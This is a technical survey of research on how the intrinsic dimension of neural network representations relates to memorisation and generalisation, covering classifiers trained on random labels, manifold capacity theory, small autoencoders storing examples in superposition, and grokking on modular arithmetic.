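From their results with shuffled labels, Ansuini and colleagues inferred that a substantial rise in dimension across the final layers could identify a network trained on inconsistent data, without a test set. But when they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer dropped sharply and then rose slowly during the first few epochs, even though there was no substantial overfitting. They concluded that dimension in this layer isn't always a reliable sign that overfitting has begun.

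The correlation of 0.94 also comes from only three families of networks (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets), and networks in the same family have much in common besides their dimension. When Ansuini and colleagues retrained one VGG-16 design 50 times from different random starting weights, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. Accuracy hardly varied between these runs, so there was little variation for dimension to explain, but the result suggests that the original correlation mostly reflects differences in design. All 14 networks were also trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, so the correlation is evidence about how well they generalise but provides little evidence about how much they have memorised.

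A hidden layer may also show little trace of memorised labels. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared representations by checking whether an image's nearest neighbour in one was also close to it in the other. In very wide networks, a moderate share of wrong labels left the hidden representations almost as informative as those learned from correct labels. The effect of the noise was clear only in the ten values from which the network computes its output probabilities. Umar and colleagues didn't measure dimension, but a dimension estimate based on neighbours could easily miss the memorisation if the neighbours stay the same.

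### Later tests on vision models

Larger comparisons have since supported the link between low intrinsic dimension and accuracy. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) examined 33 pretrained vision models, most of them trained without category labels. It estimated dimension from the shortest network of links joining all the points, whose length grows with the number of points at a rate that depends on the dimension. It measured accuracy by training a simple linear classifier on each model's final representations. On ImageNet, models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate (rank correlation −0.74). Models trained on images paired with text departed most visibly from this trend.

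Such a correlation can separate good models from bad ones without identifying the best. For each of three models, Mordacq and colleagues also trained many versions with different settings and picked the one with the lowest dimension.

| Model | Worst version | Version with lowest dimension | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 48.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

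A theorem gives one reason to expect the link. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, prove an upper limit on how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on a sample of n examples. The main term in the limit is roughly

L × C × n^(−1/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations, L measures how strongly small changes in that layer affect the loss, and C is a constant that depends on the data. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.16 for d = 5 and 0.63 for d = 20. In high dimensions a sample covers the possible representations more thinly, which leaves more room for surprises. But an upper limit only says how large the gap could be. A network with high-dimensional representations may still generalise well.

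Yu and colleagues measured each class separately in five ResNets, using images held out of training, and found that classes with higher dimension in the final layer had larger generalisation gaps. The correlation was stronger when the estimator used more neighbours, up to 500 in classes of 500 images, so the gap was more closely related to the shape of the whole class than to the dimension near each point. They also lowered dimension directly by narrowing one layer of a small network from 100 units to 10, but the later layers became more sensitive to small changes, and generalisation didn't reliably improve.

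The relationship with accuracy reverses for effective linear dimension. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) measured the participation ratio of the final representations in 52 ImageNet classifiers and found a correlation of +0.67 with accuracy after allowing for model size. Mordacq and colleagues found the same reversal in their own models, where effective rank had a rank correlation of +0.49 with accuracy. As they trained DINO, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank rose. Like Ansuini and colleagues, they treat a large gap between the two measures as a possible sign of curvature.

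A high participation ratio can also be unrelated to memorising or generalising. When Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of a trained ResNet-18, the participation ratio rose from about 10 to 229. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and the weights, where any memorised labels would be stored, didn't change.

What a high dimension indicates also depends on the task. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) studies networks that predict several continuous numbers instead of a category. Their outputs can have nearly the maximum possible dimension when test error is low, because the correct answers themselves vary in that many ways. In a classifier, a dimension that high would suggest overfitting.

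Low dimension can even be a sign of poor generalisation. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar classes and tested how well the networks' representations separated unseen classes. For each familiar class, they measured the dimension relevant to separating classes with a flat boundary. Networks with lower dimension by this measure did worse on the new classes, apparently because their features had become too specialised.

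Chou and colleagues compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet model designs. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights transferred better to other datasets when they gave the ImageNet classes both higher dimension and a higher value of a second geometric measure. This relationship can reverse when dimension is measured on the classes in the new dataset. In a ResNet-18 studied in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), the dimension of those classes rose as transfer failed.

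## Classifiers trained on wrong labels: the dimension of each class falls

In 2021, Stephenson and colleagues trained classifiers on partly random labels and found that the dimension of the relabelled images fell as the networks memorised them. This looks like the opposite of what Ma et al. and Ansuini et al. found, but those studies measured test images from all classes together. Stephenson and colleagues measured training images one class at a time, and they used the dimension that affects how well a flat boundary can separate the classes.

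Their paper provides the main evidence from classifiers that memorised examples lie in low-dimensional regions. The strength of this evidence depends on how one groups the images and what one compares their dimension with.

### How many classes a plane can separate

The measure comes from a theory of how many classes a linear classifier can tell apart. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) begins with single points. Four points on a sheet of paper, no two in line with the origin, can be divided between two sides in 16 ways, and a straight line through the origin can produce 8 of these. A theorem by Thomas Cover extends this to any number of dimensions. With twice as many points as dimensions, a plane through the origin (a flat boundary of whatever dimension is needed) can produce exactly half of all the divisions. It can produce most of them when there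 are fewer points, and only a minority when there are more. The capacity for single points is therefore two per dimension.

Manifold capacity applies the same idea to whole classes. Each class goes to a random side of the plane, and all its images must fall on that side. If P is the largest number of classes for which a plane can still produce most of these divisions in a layer with N units, the manifold capacity is α = P/N. Very compact classes behave like single points, so α is close to 2. A group of 50 unrelated images behaves like 50 separate points, so α falls to 2/50, or 0.04, the lowest value possible for groups of that size.

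### Where the plane touches a class

The capacity depends on the shape of each class where the plane touches it. This point, called the anchor point, varies from one random division to the next. If the plane touches the class at several points, the anchor point is a weighted combination of those points.

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) defines the radius R and dimension D of a class from its anchor points:

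R² = average of |s|²

D = average of (t·s/|s|)²

Here s is the anchor point, measured from the centre of the class in units of the centre's distance from the origin. The vector t represents the influence of the other classes. It has one component for each direction in which the class varies, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1.

For a round ball, the anchor point always lies in line with t. The quantity in brackets is then the length of t, and its average square is the number of directions the ball extends in. A long needle with a slight thickness in a hundred other directions takes 101 coordinates to describe, but the anchor point is nearly always close to one of its two tips, so the needle's dimension by this definition is about 1. In general, D can't be larger than the number of directions the class spans, and it can be much smaller.

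The anchor points also determine the capacity:

1/α = average of [max(0, t₀ + t·s)]² / (1 + |s|²)

where t₀ is one more random number of the same kind, for the direction of the class's centre. The maximum is zero when the plane would clear the class anyway. For a ball, the formula becomes

1/α = average of [max(0, R√D − t₀)]² / (1 + R²).

Stephenson and colleagues note that this simpler formula also works approximately for classes of other shapes, if R and D are calculated from the anchor points and the class centres lie in random positions. In real networks the centres are correlated, so they first removed the directions in which the centres lie. They also measured capacity directly, by searching for the number of features at which a plane could produce about half of the random divisions, and the results matched the theory.

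The table gives some values from the ball formula.

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Classes separable with 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.36 | 184 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 171 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 93 |

Halving either the radius or the dimension nearly doubles the number of classes that fit. For small radii, capacity depends almost entirely on R√D, so a class can have four times the dimension with almost no loss of capacity if its radius is half as large. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) also describes this trade-off.

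High dimension reduces the number of classes a plane can separate, because a plane can avoid cutting a widely spread class only by running parallel to every direction in which the class spreads. Each such direction uses up one of the N numbers that fix the plane's orientation, so a plane can separate only about N/D very large classes of dimension D. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) describes this loss as prohibitive when D is large.

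### One training set, four kinds of group

Stephenson and colleagues trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 also on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In the main runs, they gave half the training images random labels. They trained without weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) until the network fitted more than 99% of the training labels or reached 1,000 epochs. The networks memorised CIFAR-100 almost completely and Tiny ImageNet only partly.

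They then compared four kinds of group. Permuted groups contain relabelled images sorted by random label, and restored groups contain the same images sorted by what they show. Unpermuted groups contain correctly labelled training images, and test groups contain new images. For each kind, they measured 100 classes of 50 images at every layer and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Every group has the same number of images, so sample size can't explain a difference between them. Fifty points span at most 49 directions around their centre, so no measured dimension can be higher than 49.

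About one random label in a hundred is correct by chance, and Stephenson and colleagues deliberately kept the images with these labels in the permuted groups. If they had removed them, the label "cat" would have shown that an image was not a cat, and the network could have learned something general from the random labels without memorising.

### The fall in the last layers

They measured each network twice, at the epoch with the best test accuracy and at the end of training. The results for the later layers of VGG-16 were as follows.

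| Group | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Capacity rises with depth; radius and dimension fall | Much the same |
| Restored | Similar to unpermuted | Capacity lower than at the best epoch |
| Test | Similar to restored | Similar to restored |
| Permuted | Capacity stays near 0.04 | Capacity rises sharply; radius and dimension fall |

At the best epoch, the network had arranged the relabelled images by what they showed, even though it was being trained on their random labels, and it classified many of them correctly. By the final epoch it had rearranged them by their random labels, but only from the second-to-last convolutional layer onwards. In the earlier layers the geometry had hardly changed, and images of cats were still grouped together whatever their labels.

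The pattern was similar in the other networks. In ResNet-18, the permuted groups became separable only in the last two of the layers measured. In AlexNet, the change was smaller and covered the last three layers. Stephenson and colleagues found the same trends for other proportions of random labels. The more labels they randomised, the lower the final capacity of the test groups in the last layer.

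### Lower than before, or lower than the other images

The dimension of the permuted groups was lower in the last layers than in the earlier ones, and lower after memorisation than before it. Stephenson and colleagues do not claim that it fell below the dimension of the unpermuted groups, which had already shrunk in the same layers. Their result supports the claim that a group of images loses dimensions when a classifier memorises a common label for them, but it doesn't establish that memorised images have a lower dimension than images the network classifies by generalising.

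The dimension of the permuted groups could also fall further because it was higher before memorisation. A permuted group labelled "cat" contained images of up to a hundred kinds of object, whereas an unpermuted one contained only cats.

If training continues long enough, any difference between the two kinds of group may disappear. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) describes neural collapse, in which all the training images with the same label move towards a single point in the last hidden layer. It cites earlier work that found this even in networks trained on completely random labels. A single point has dimension zero whether the network reached it by learning a rule or by memorising.

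Classes also shrink when the labels are correct. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* followed a VGG-11 network as it learned CIFAR-10 and found that the classes contracted first, then changed arrangement several more times after accuracy had levelled off. In the small two-layer networks whose features changed most, the radius of the classes grew late in training while their dimension kept falling.

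Looking at a network's predictions is a more direct way to detect memorised labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measures how strongly the predictions depend on the given labels once the true class is known. A network's predictions for cats depend on which of them are labelled "ship" if it has memorised the labels, but not if it has learned only what cats look like. Class dimension falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

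### The same points under two groupings

Even in a layer with two units, the dimension can fall for one grouping and rise for another. Suppose four training images have random labels, two of which happen to be correct. The table gives their positions in the layer before and after the network memorises the labels.

| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat labelled "ship" | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
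| Ship labelled "cat" | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ship labelled "ship" | (4, 0) | (1, 4) |

The two images that show cats start at the same point and end up 4 units apart, so the dimension of that group rises from zero to one. The two images labelled "cat" start 4 units apart and end up 1 unit apart. If training removed the remaining distance, they would coincide, and the dimension of their group would fall from one to zero. The four images together start on a line and end up at the corners of a rectangle, so the dimension of the whole cloud rises from one to two.

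The local dimension can also rise, because a mislabelled image may remain an outlier in its new group, as Ma and colleagues describe. This can happen even when the group has become much more compact.

The result also depends on which images are measured. Stephenson and colleagues found that classes of test images became harder to separate in the last layers as memorisation proceeded, which is consistent with the earlier results. Dimension falls in the training images when they are grouped by the labels the network memorised.

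### How memorising spreads out new images

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on new images in networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each, followed by a last hidden layer of two units. They chose two classes at a time from four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and randomised between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels.

They measured memorisation by adding up the distances from each relabelled training image to the centre of the test images from its true class. The total is higher when the network places a cat labelled "ship" among the ships rather than among the cats. They compared this total with the dilation of the test classes, which is the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes. With standard training, the square root of the dilation rose roughly in proportion to memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too great.

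They suggest this happens because similar pictures tend to receive similar representations. To classify one cat as a ship, the network must become sensitive to small differences between cats, which also spreads out the representations of cats it has never seen. Dilation measures spread, not dimension, so the experiment doesn't show that the representations of test images varied in more directions. It does show that the representations of memorised training images and new images can change in opposite ways.

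Label smoothing, which softens the training target (for example, from 100% "cat" to 95% "cat" and 5% "ship"), reduced both effects. The networks memorised less, but for a given amount of memorisation, the test classes were as spread out as with standard training. Nguyen and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a network can move mislabelled images away from their true class only if its classes spread out more. For two classes and a small share of wrong labels, they proved that label smoothing reduces relative spread in this model. The model leaves out any memorisation of correctly labelled images.

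### Dimension and the width of the network

Stephenson and colleagues found another link between high dimension and poor generalisation when they varied network size. As networks get larger, test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The error tends to peak at about the size where a network can first fit all its training labels, and wrong labels make the peak higher.

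In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels randomised, the dimension of the classes of test images at the end of training fell, rose and fell again as the networks got wider, as the test error did. The other two geometric measures, the radius of the classes and the correlation between their centres, showed no such reversal.

They suggest two competing effects. A wider layer has more directions for a class to spread into, so the class's dimension can rise. But it also has more room between classes, so the boundary doesn't have to lie as close to them, and the dimension at the boundary can fall. They leave the mechanism as an open question.

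Umar and colleagues also found double descent in how consistently networks represent the same images as neighbours. Copies of a network trained from different random starting weights were less consistent at the sizes where test error rose, and more consistent again in still larger networks. The extra dimensions that Stephenson and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect arrangements that vary between training runs, though neither experiment tested this.

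### Regions of possible pictures

The set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class does have a lower dimension when the network was trained on random labels. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension of these sets in pixel space in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*. Most of the pictures in these sets look like nothing in the training set.

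Fort and colleagues' method relies on the fact that two shapes generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. In a room, for example, a straight line will usually hit a large sheet but miss another line. They took random flat slices through the space of pictures and searched each slice for a picture that the network would confidently call, say, a cat. If they needed slices of at least d dimensions to find one reliably, the region of such pictures had an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d, since a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates.

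For a well-trained network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. More accurate and more robust networks had regions of higher dimension, while training on random labels lowered the dimension. This drop agrees with the claim that memorisation is associated with low dimension, but it concerns the pictures the network would classify as cats, not how it represents the cat pictures it was trained on. The measure also depends partly on how large a region appears from the starting picture, so a lower value can mean either that the region is smaller or that it extends in fewer directions.

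### Resetting one layer at a time

If memorising labels rearranges the images in the last layers, undoing the changes there should restore generalisation. Stephenson and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 network that had trained for 1,000 epochs. They reset one layer's weights to their values from an earlier epoch and left the other layers unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value during training, even though the three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting early layers did not produce a similar recovery.

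Resetting the last layer also recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy in AlexNet. In ResNet-18, the effect appeared in the last two layers, and the very last one worked best with its random starting weights.

This doesn't prove that the last layers store the wrong labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) reset layers in networks trained with 10% wrong labels and measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images. Resetting the final layers had little effect, even when the weights came from a point in training when the network had learned fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset.

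In a second test, they reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The other layers must have retained enough information to identify those images. Maini and colleagues found that switching off a handful of units, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change the prediction for a memorised image.

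The two sets of results are compatible, because a late layer can spoil predictions for new images without being the only place that holds the wrong labels. The experiments also differed in the share of wrong labels and the length of training. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about which layers memorise, perhaps because they use different definitions and experimental designs.

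Other evidence confirms that the classes can remain fairly easy to distinguish inside a network whose final output is poor. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) built a simple classifier from the activations in each layer of networks that had memorised wrong labels. For each class, the classifier finds the directions that explain 99% of the variance, then assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's representation. Even when built with the wrong labels, the classifier for at least one layer was usually more accurate on test images than the network itself. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by up to 119%, more than doubling it, and by up to 229% when built with the true labels.

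### Why random labels have little effect at first

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why networks learn the correct labels before they memorise the random ones. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For a weight that connects a unit in the last hidden layer to the output "cat", the gradient has two parts. One depends on the labels, and its size is the average of

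(1 if the label is "cat", otherwise 0) × (unit's activation − its average activation).

The second part has the same form but the opposite sign, and it uses the network's predicted probability of "cat" in place of the label. At the start of training, the network gives every class nearly the same probability, so this part is close to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

The first part doesn't cancel if cats have something in common. Suppose a unit's activation is on average 0.5 higher for cats than for other images, and varies with a standard deviation of 1. For 250 correctly labelled cats, the average deviation is about 0.5. For 250 images labelled "cat" at random, the deviations are as likely to be negative as positive, and their average is typically about 1/√250, or 0.06. The correctly labelled images therefore have about eight times as much influence on the weight, and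 this advantage grows with the size of the dataset.

Measurements during training were consistent with this. In the early epochs, the label-dependent part of the gradient was much larger for the unpermuted images than for the permuted ones, except in the last two layers of AlexNet, where the permuted images also had a substantial effect. Late in training, the total gradients from the two kinds of image were similar in size. Maini and colleagues found that mislabelled images could have a large influence by the middle of training. In one network, the 10% of images with wrong labels contributed as much to the gradient as all the others combined, and pulled the weights in nearly the opposite direction.

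This explains the order of learning but not why the dimension falls only in the last layers. Gradients in the early layers were not especially small, so those layers could have changed too. Stephenson and colleagues speculate that early layers can compute only simple features of an image, and that images with the same random label have few simple features in common.

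## Small autoencoders that store examples instead of features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. It has no labels to memorise, but it can still store individual training examples instead of learning the features they share. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that very small autoencoders did this when trained on few examples. The researchers also measured how much of a dimension each example occupied, which they call dimensionality. This quantity is not an intrinsic dimension.

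### Two features in one unit

The experiment builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each artificial input in that paper is a list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The features stand in for properties of real data, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. Elhage and colleagues found that a network can store more features than it has hidden units by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition.

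Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, where two features, each 0 or 1, share a single hidden unit. The unit's value is the first feature minus the second, so it is 1 when only the first is on and −1 when only the second is on. The output layer can separate them with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the ReLU to the unit's value gives the first feature, and applying it to the negative of that value gives the second.

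This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on once in 10,000 inputs, and the outputs explain about 99% of the variance of each feature. Without the ReLU, the best linear formula explains only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

Superposition therefore suits things that rarely occur together. Memorised examples are an ideal case, because the network receives only one at a time.

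### A share of a dimension

To measure how much room an item has, Elhage and colleagues compare its vector hᵢ with the vectors of all the items:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length 1, and ĥᵢ·hⱼ is how far item j extends in the direction of item i. The sum includes item i itself. An item has a share of 1 if no other item overlaps its direction, and two equal and opposite vectors each have a share of 1/2.

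Suppose five vectors of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each is 72° from two of the others and 144° from the other two. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, and each vector's share is 1/2.5 = 0.4. For a regular polygon with T corners (T ≥ 3), the squared cosines add up to T/2, so each share is 2/T.

The five shares of 0.4 add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions the vectors span. So with T examples and m hidden units, the average share is at most m/T, whether the network memorises or not.

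### From examples to features

Henighan and colleagues used inputs with 10,000 features. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so about ten were active in a typical input. They then rescaled every input to length 1. The network had only two hidden units and computed

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the input, W is a table of weights that the network uses both to compress and to expand, and b is a list of constants called biases. They calculated shares for two sets of vectors: the hidden vectors h of the training examples, and the columns of W, which give one direction per feature.

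With up to several hundred training examples, the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon, and each had the expected share of 2/T. The feature directions were scattered irregularly. With more than about 5,000 examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the other 9,995. The shares of those five were noticeably below 2/5, because the many small contributions from the other features added up in the denominator. Between these two ranges, neither the hidden vectors nor the feature directions had a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rose to a peak, much like the double descent seen in classifiers.

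The polygon raises the question of how two numbers can identify hundreds of examples. If T examples have no active features in common, a network can reproduce all of them by placing them evenly around a circle and setting the biases so that each example's features appear only when h points at that example. For the ReLU to cut off the neighbouring examples, the radius r of the circle must satisfy

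r² × (1 − cos(360°/T)) ≥ 1.

This requires a radius of 1.2 for 5 examples, 22.5 for 100 and 225 for 1,000. The number of units doesn't limit how many examples the network can store, but storing more requires larger weights, and the differences between neighbouring examples become small relative to the size of the numbers. Henighan and colleagues therefore note that the network could memorise any number of such examples if it calculated with unlimited precision.

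"Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent" treats a network as memorising when it uses single examples as its features. In an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, one reader questioned whether this is really memorisation, arguing that a hundred examples that barely overlap fit a hundred fixed patterns just as well as 10,000 independent features, so the training data can't show which is true. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, replied that only the networks that learned the features did better than chance on new inputs.

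They did so by a tiny margin. An output of all zeros has an error of 1, and reproducing five of 10,000 equally common features perfectly would reduce that error by about 0.05%. The experiment is better evidence that networks change what they store than that they generalise well.

### Replications and a correction

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but at different dataset sizes. The disorder began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test error reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the differences.

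Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, published another replication on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He used 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, and saw the transition with datasets a tenth of the size. This fits Jermyn's finding, from varying how often features were active, that networks learned features once each had occurred about ten times in the training data. Changing the penalty on large weights didn't move the transition. Hobbhahn also found a peak in test error with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

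When he reran Elhage and colleagues' experiments on storing features, he could reproduce their results if every bias started at zero, but other starting values gave significantly different results. The tidy shapes therefore depend partly on the biases' starting values. He didn't report the same test for the polygons of memorised examples.

The disorder in the middle was largely a failure of training. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and found that a memorising solution had the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples. So many of the original networks had learned features even though memorising would have fitted their training data better.

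The better-trained networks also changed what they memorised. Only about 1% of pairs of examples share an active feature, but in a dataset of 1,000 each example overlaps with about ten others, and exact memorisation breaks down at around this size. As datasets grew larger, the networks gradually moved from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with features in common. This makes the distinction between memorising and generalising less clear, since a cluster captures something that its members share.

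Henighan and colleagues found the peak in test error in networks with four hidden units as well as two, so it is not limited to two-unit networks, which are especially hard to train. With four units, though, a strong enough penalty on large weights removed the peak.

### Repeated examples

A single network can store both examples and features. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored four features, and it stored the repeated example where the fifth would have been. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no features.

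A rough count shows why a few copies are enough. In a dataset of 30,000, each feature is active about 30 times, so learning it improves about 30 output values. An example has about ten active features, so memorising one that appears R times improves about 10R values. Memorising is therefore the better use of space once R exceeds 3. In larger datasets, Jermyn's results followed this rule, but with a threshold about 0.4 times the predicted one. In smaller datasets, memorising took more copies than the rule predicts.

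He counted a repeated example as memorised if its share was in the top 0.1% of all examples. Memorised examples therefore have high shares by definition, so the experiment isn't independent evidence that they do.

### Why a share is not an intrinsic dimension

A share measures crowding, whereas an intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which points can vary. Adding more examples to the circle changes one but not the other:

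| Measure | 10 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a dimension per example | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the circle | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio of the hidden vectors | 2 | 2 |

TwoNN cannot estimate the dimension of a regular polygon. Each corner's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every logarithm in the formula is zero.

The low share of each memorised example is therefore not evidence that memorisation lowers intrinsic dimension. Shares are even lower when the network learns features. A hundred memorised examples have shares of 0.02 each, while 100,000 examples in a network that has learned features average at most 0.00002 each, because together they still have only two dimensions.

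Shares also depend on the lengths of the vectors. If two examples lie in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 3, their shares are 0.1 and 0.9. A vector of length 0.001 has a share of 1 if nothing else overlaps its direction, but the share drops to 0 if its length is 0. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, checked whether the features' shares added up to the number of dimensions in 12 small trained networks. Because of such jumps, the answer for two of the networks depended on whether they left out very short vectors.

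### High shares for unusual digits

Olah extended the idea to a network with 512 hidden units that classified MNIST digits. Real images have overlapping features, so he looked for the direction v in which each training image stands out most:

D*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v·hⱼ)²

Most images had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher than was typical, and these tended to be oddly drawn digits. Olah tentatively suggested that the network had memorised them as special cases. If so, each memorised example would take up a larger fraction of a dimension than an ordinary one.

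In *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, Hobbhahn reproduced the pattern but also found reasons to doubt this interpretation. Training a network from random weights barely changed the images' scores or their ranking. An untrained network hasn't memorised anything, so a high score may only mean that an image is unusual. Hobbhahn also expected the training images that the network misclassified to have low scores, but they were spread fairly evenly over the range.

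### One unit for each stored image

With more hidden units, an autoencoder can store each example without overlap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a two-layer autoencoder that removes noise from images. They proved that training can settle into a solution that stores each image in the weights of its own hidden unit, if there are at least as many hidden units as training images and the images are different enough from one another. In their experiment, the weights learned from five photographs of faces looked like those faces, while the weights learned from 10,000 captured patterns common to many faces.

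A noisy copy of a stored image activates almost only that image's unit. The hidden vectors of the stored images are therefore nearly at right angles to each other, which gives each a share of about 1. In the two-unit network, each of a hundred memorised examples had a share of 0.02. Both networks memorise, so the difference comes from the number of hidden dimensions available per example.

This wider autoencoder does support a link between memorisation and low dimension, but for a different set of points, namely the outputs it can produce near a given image. Near a stored image, only one unit responds, so the output is always that image multiplied by some number and can vary in only one direction. When the autoencoder has learned common patterns instead, several units respond to the same face, and the output can vary in several directions. The two-unit network could not have shown this contrast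 clearly, because its outputs depend on just two numbers and so can vary in at most two directions, whatever it has stored.

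## Delayed generalisation on arithmetic tasks: dimension falls when memorising ends

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 90 + 20 equals 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums, and a small network can learn them all from a random 30%. It soon gets the training sums right but fails on most of the others. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands of further training steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

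Grokking is useful for studying memorisation and dimension because researchers can compare the same network at different points in training. The sums and their answers stay the same while the network goes from memorising the answers to working them out, whereas the experiments on wrong labels compared different images, or networks trained on different labels. Here a network counts as memorising when it answers nearly all the training sums correctly but still does badly on unseen ones. This definition applies to the whole network at one moment in training, so it can't identify which individual sums are memorised.

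### Numbers on a circle

The rule that networks learn for modular addition needs few dimensions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in small transformers, and Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, describe the steps. The network turns each number into an angle, for example 360° × (number/97), and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines two angles α and β with formulas such as

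cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The angles for 90 and 20 are 334.0° and 74.2°. They add up to 408.2°, which is a full turn plus 48.2°, the angle for 13. Wrapping around needs no separate step, and the method works for sums outside the training data.

In practice a network uses several circles and multiplies the angle by a different whole number for each. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra (2026) studied in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, about four circles accounted for 90% of the pattern in the embedding, the table that gives each number its vector. Four circles need eight coordinates, but the numbers still lie on a single closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of one.

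*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) concludes that the best representation for this task has few dimensions because the task has a simple structure. We should therefore expect dimension to fall when a network learns the circles. Dimension might fall less, or not at all, on a task with a more complicated rule.

### Hidden states before and after grokking

In an early study, *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last layer's representations of unseen examples. In the networks that grokked, the estimated dimension dropped suddenly as accuracy on these examples rose. The lowest estimate averaged 8.5 in these networks and 16.2 in those that had not grokked by the end of training. In some runs with little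 training data, the dimension jumped as grokking began, then fell below its earlier level.

In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) measured local dimension on the training sums themselves. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 197, using between 10% and 50% of all the sums. They applied TwoNN to the 64 nearest neighbours of each token's last-layer vector, then averaged the results. The local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every case. In the networks that grokked, it then dropped as accuracy on unseen sums began to climb. The networks trained on only 10% or 15% of the sums never generalised, and their local dimension stayed roughly level after the initial rise.

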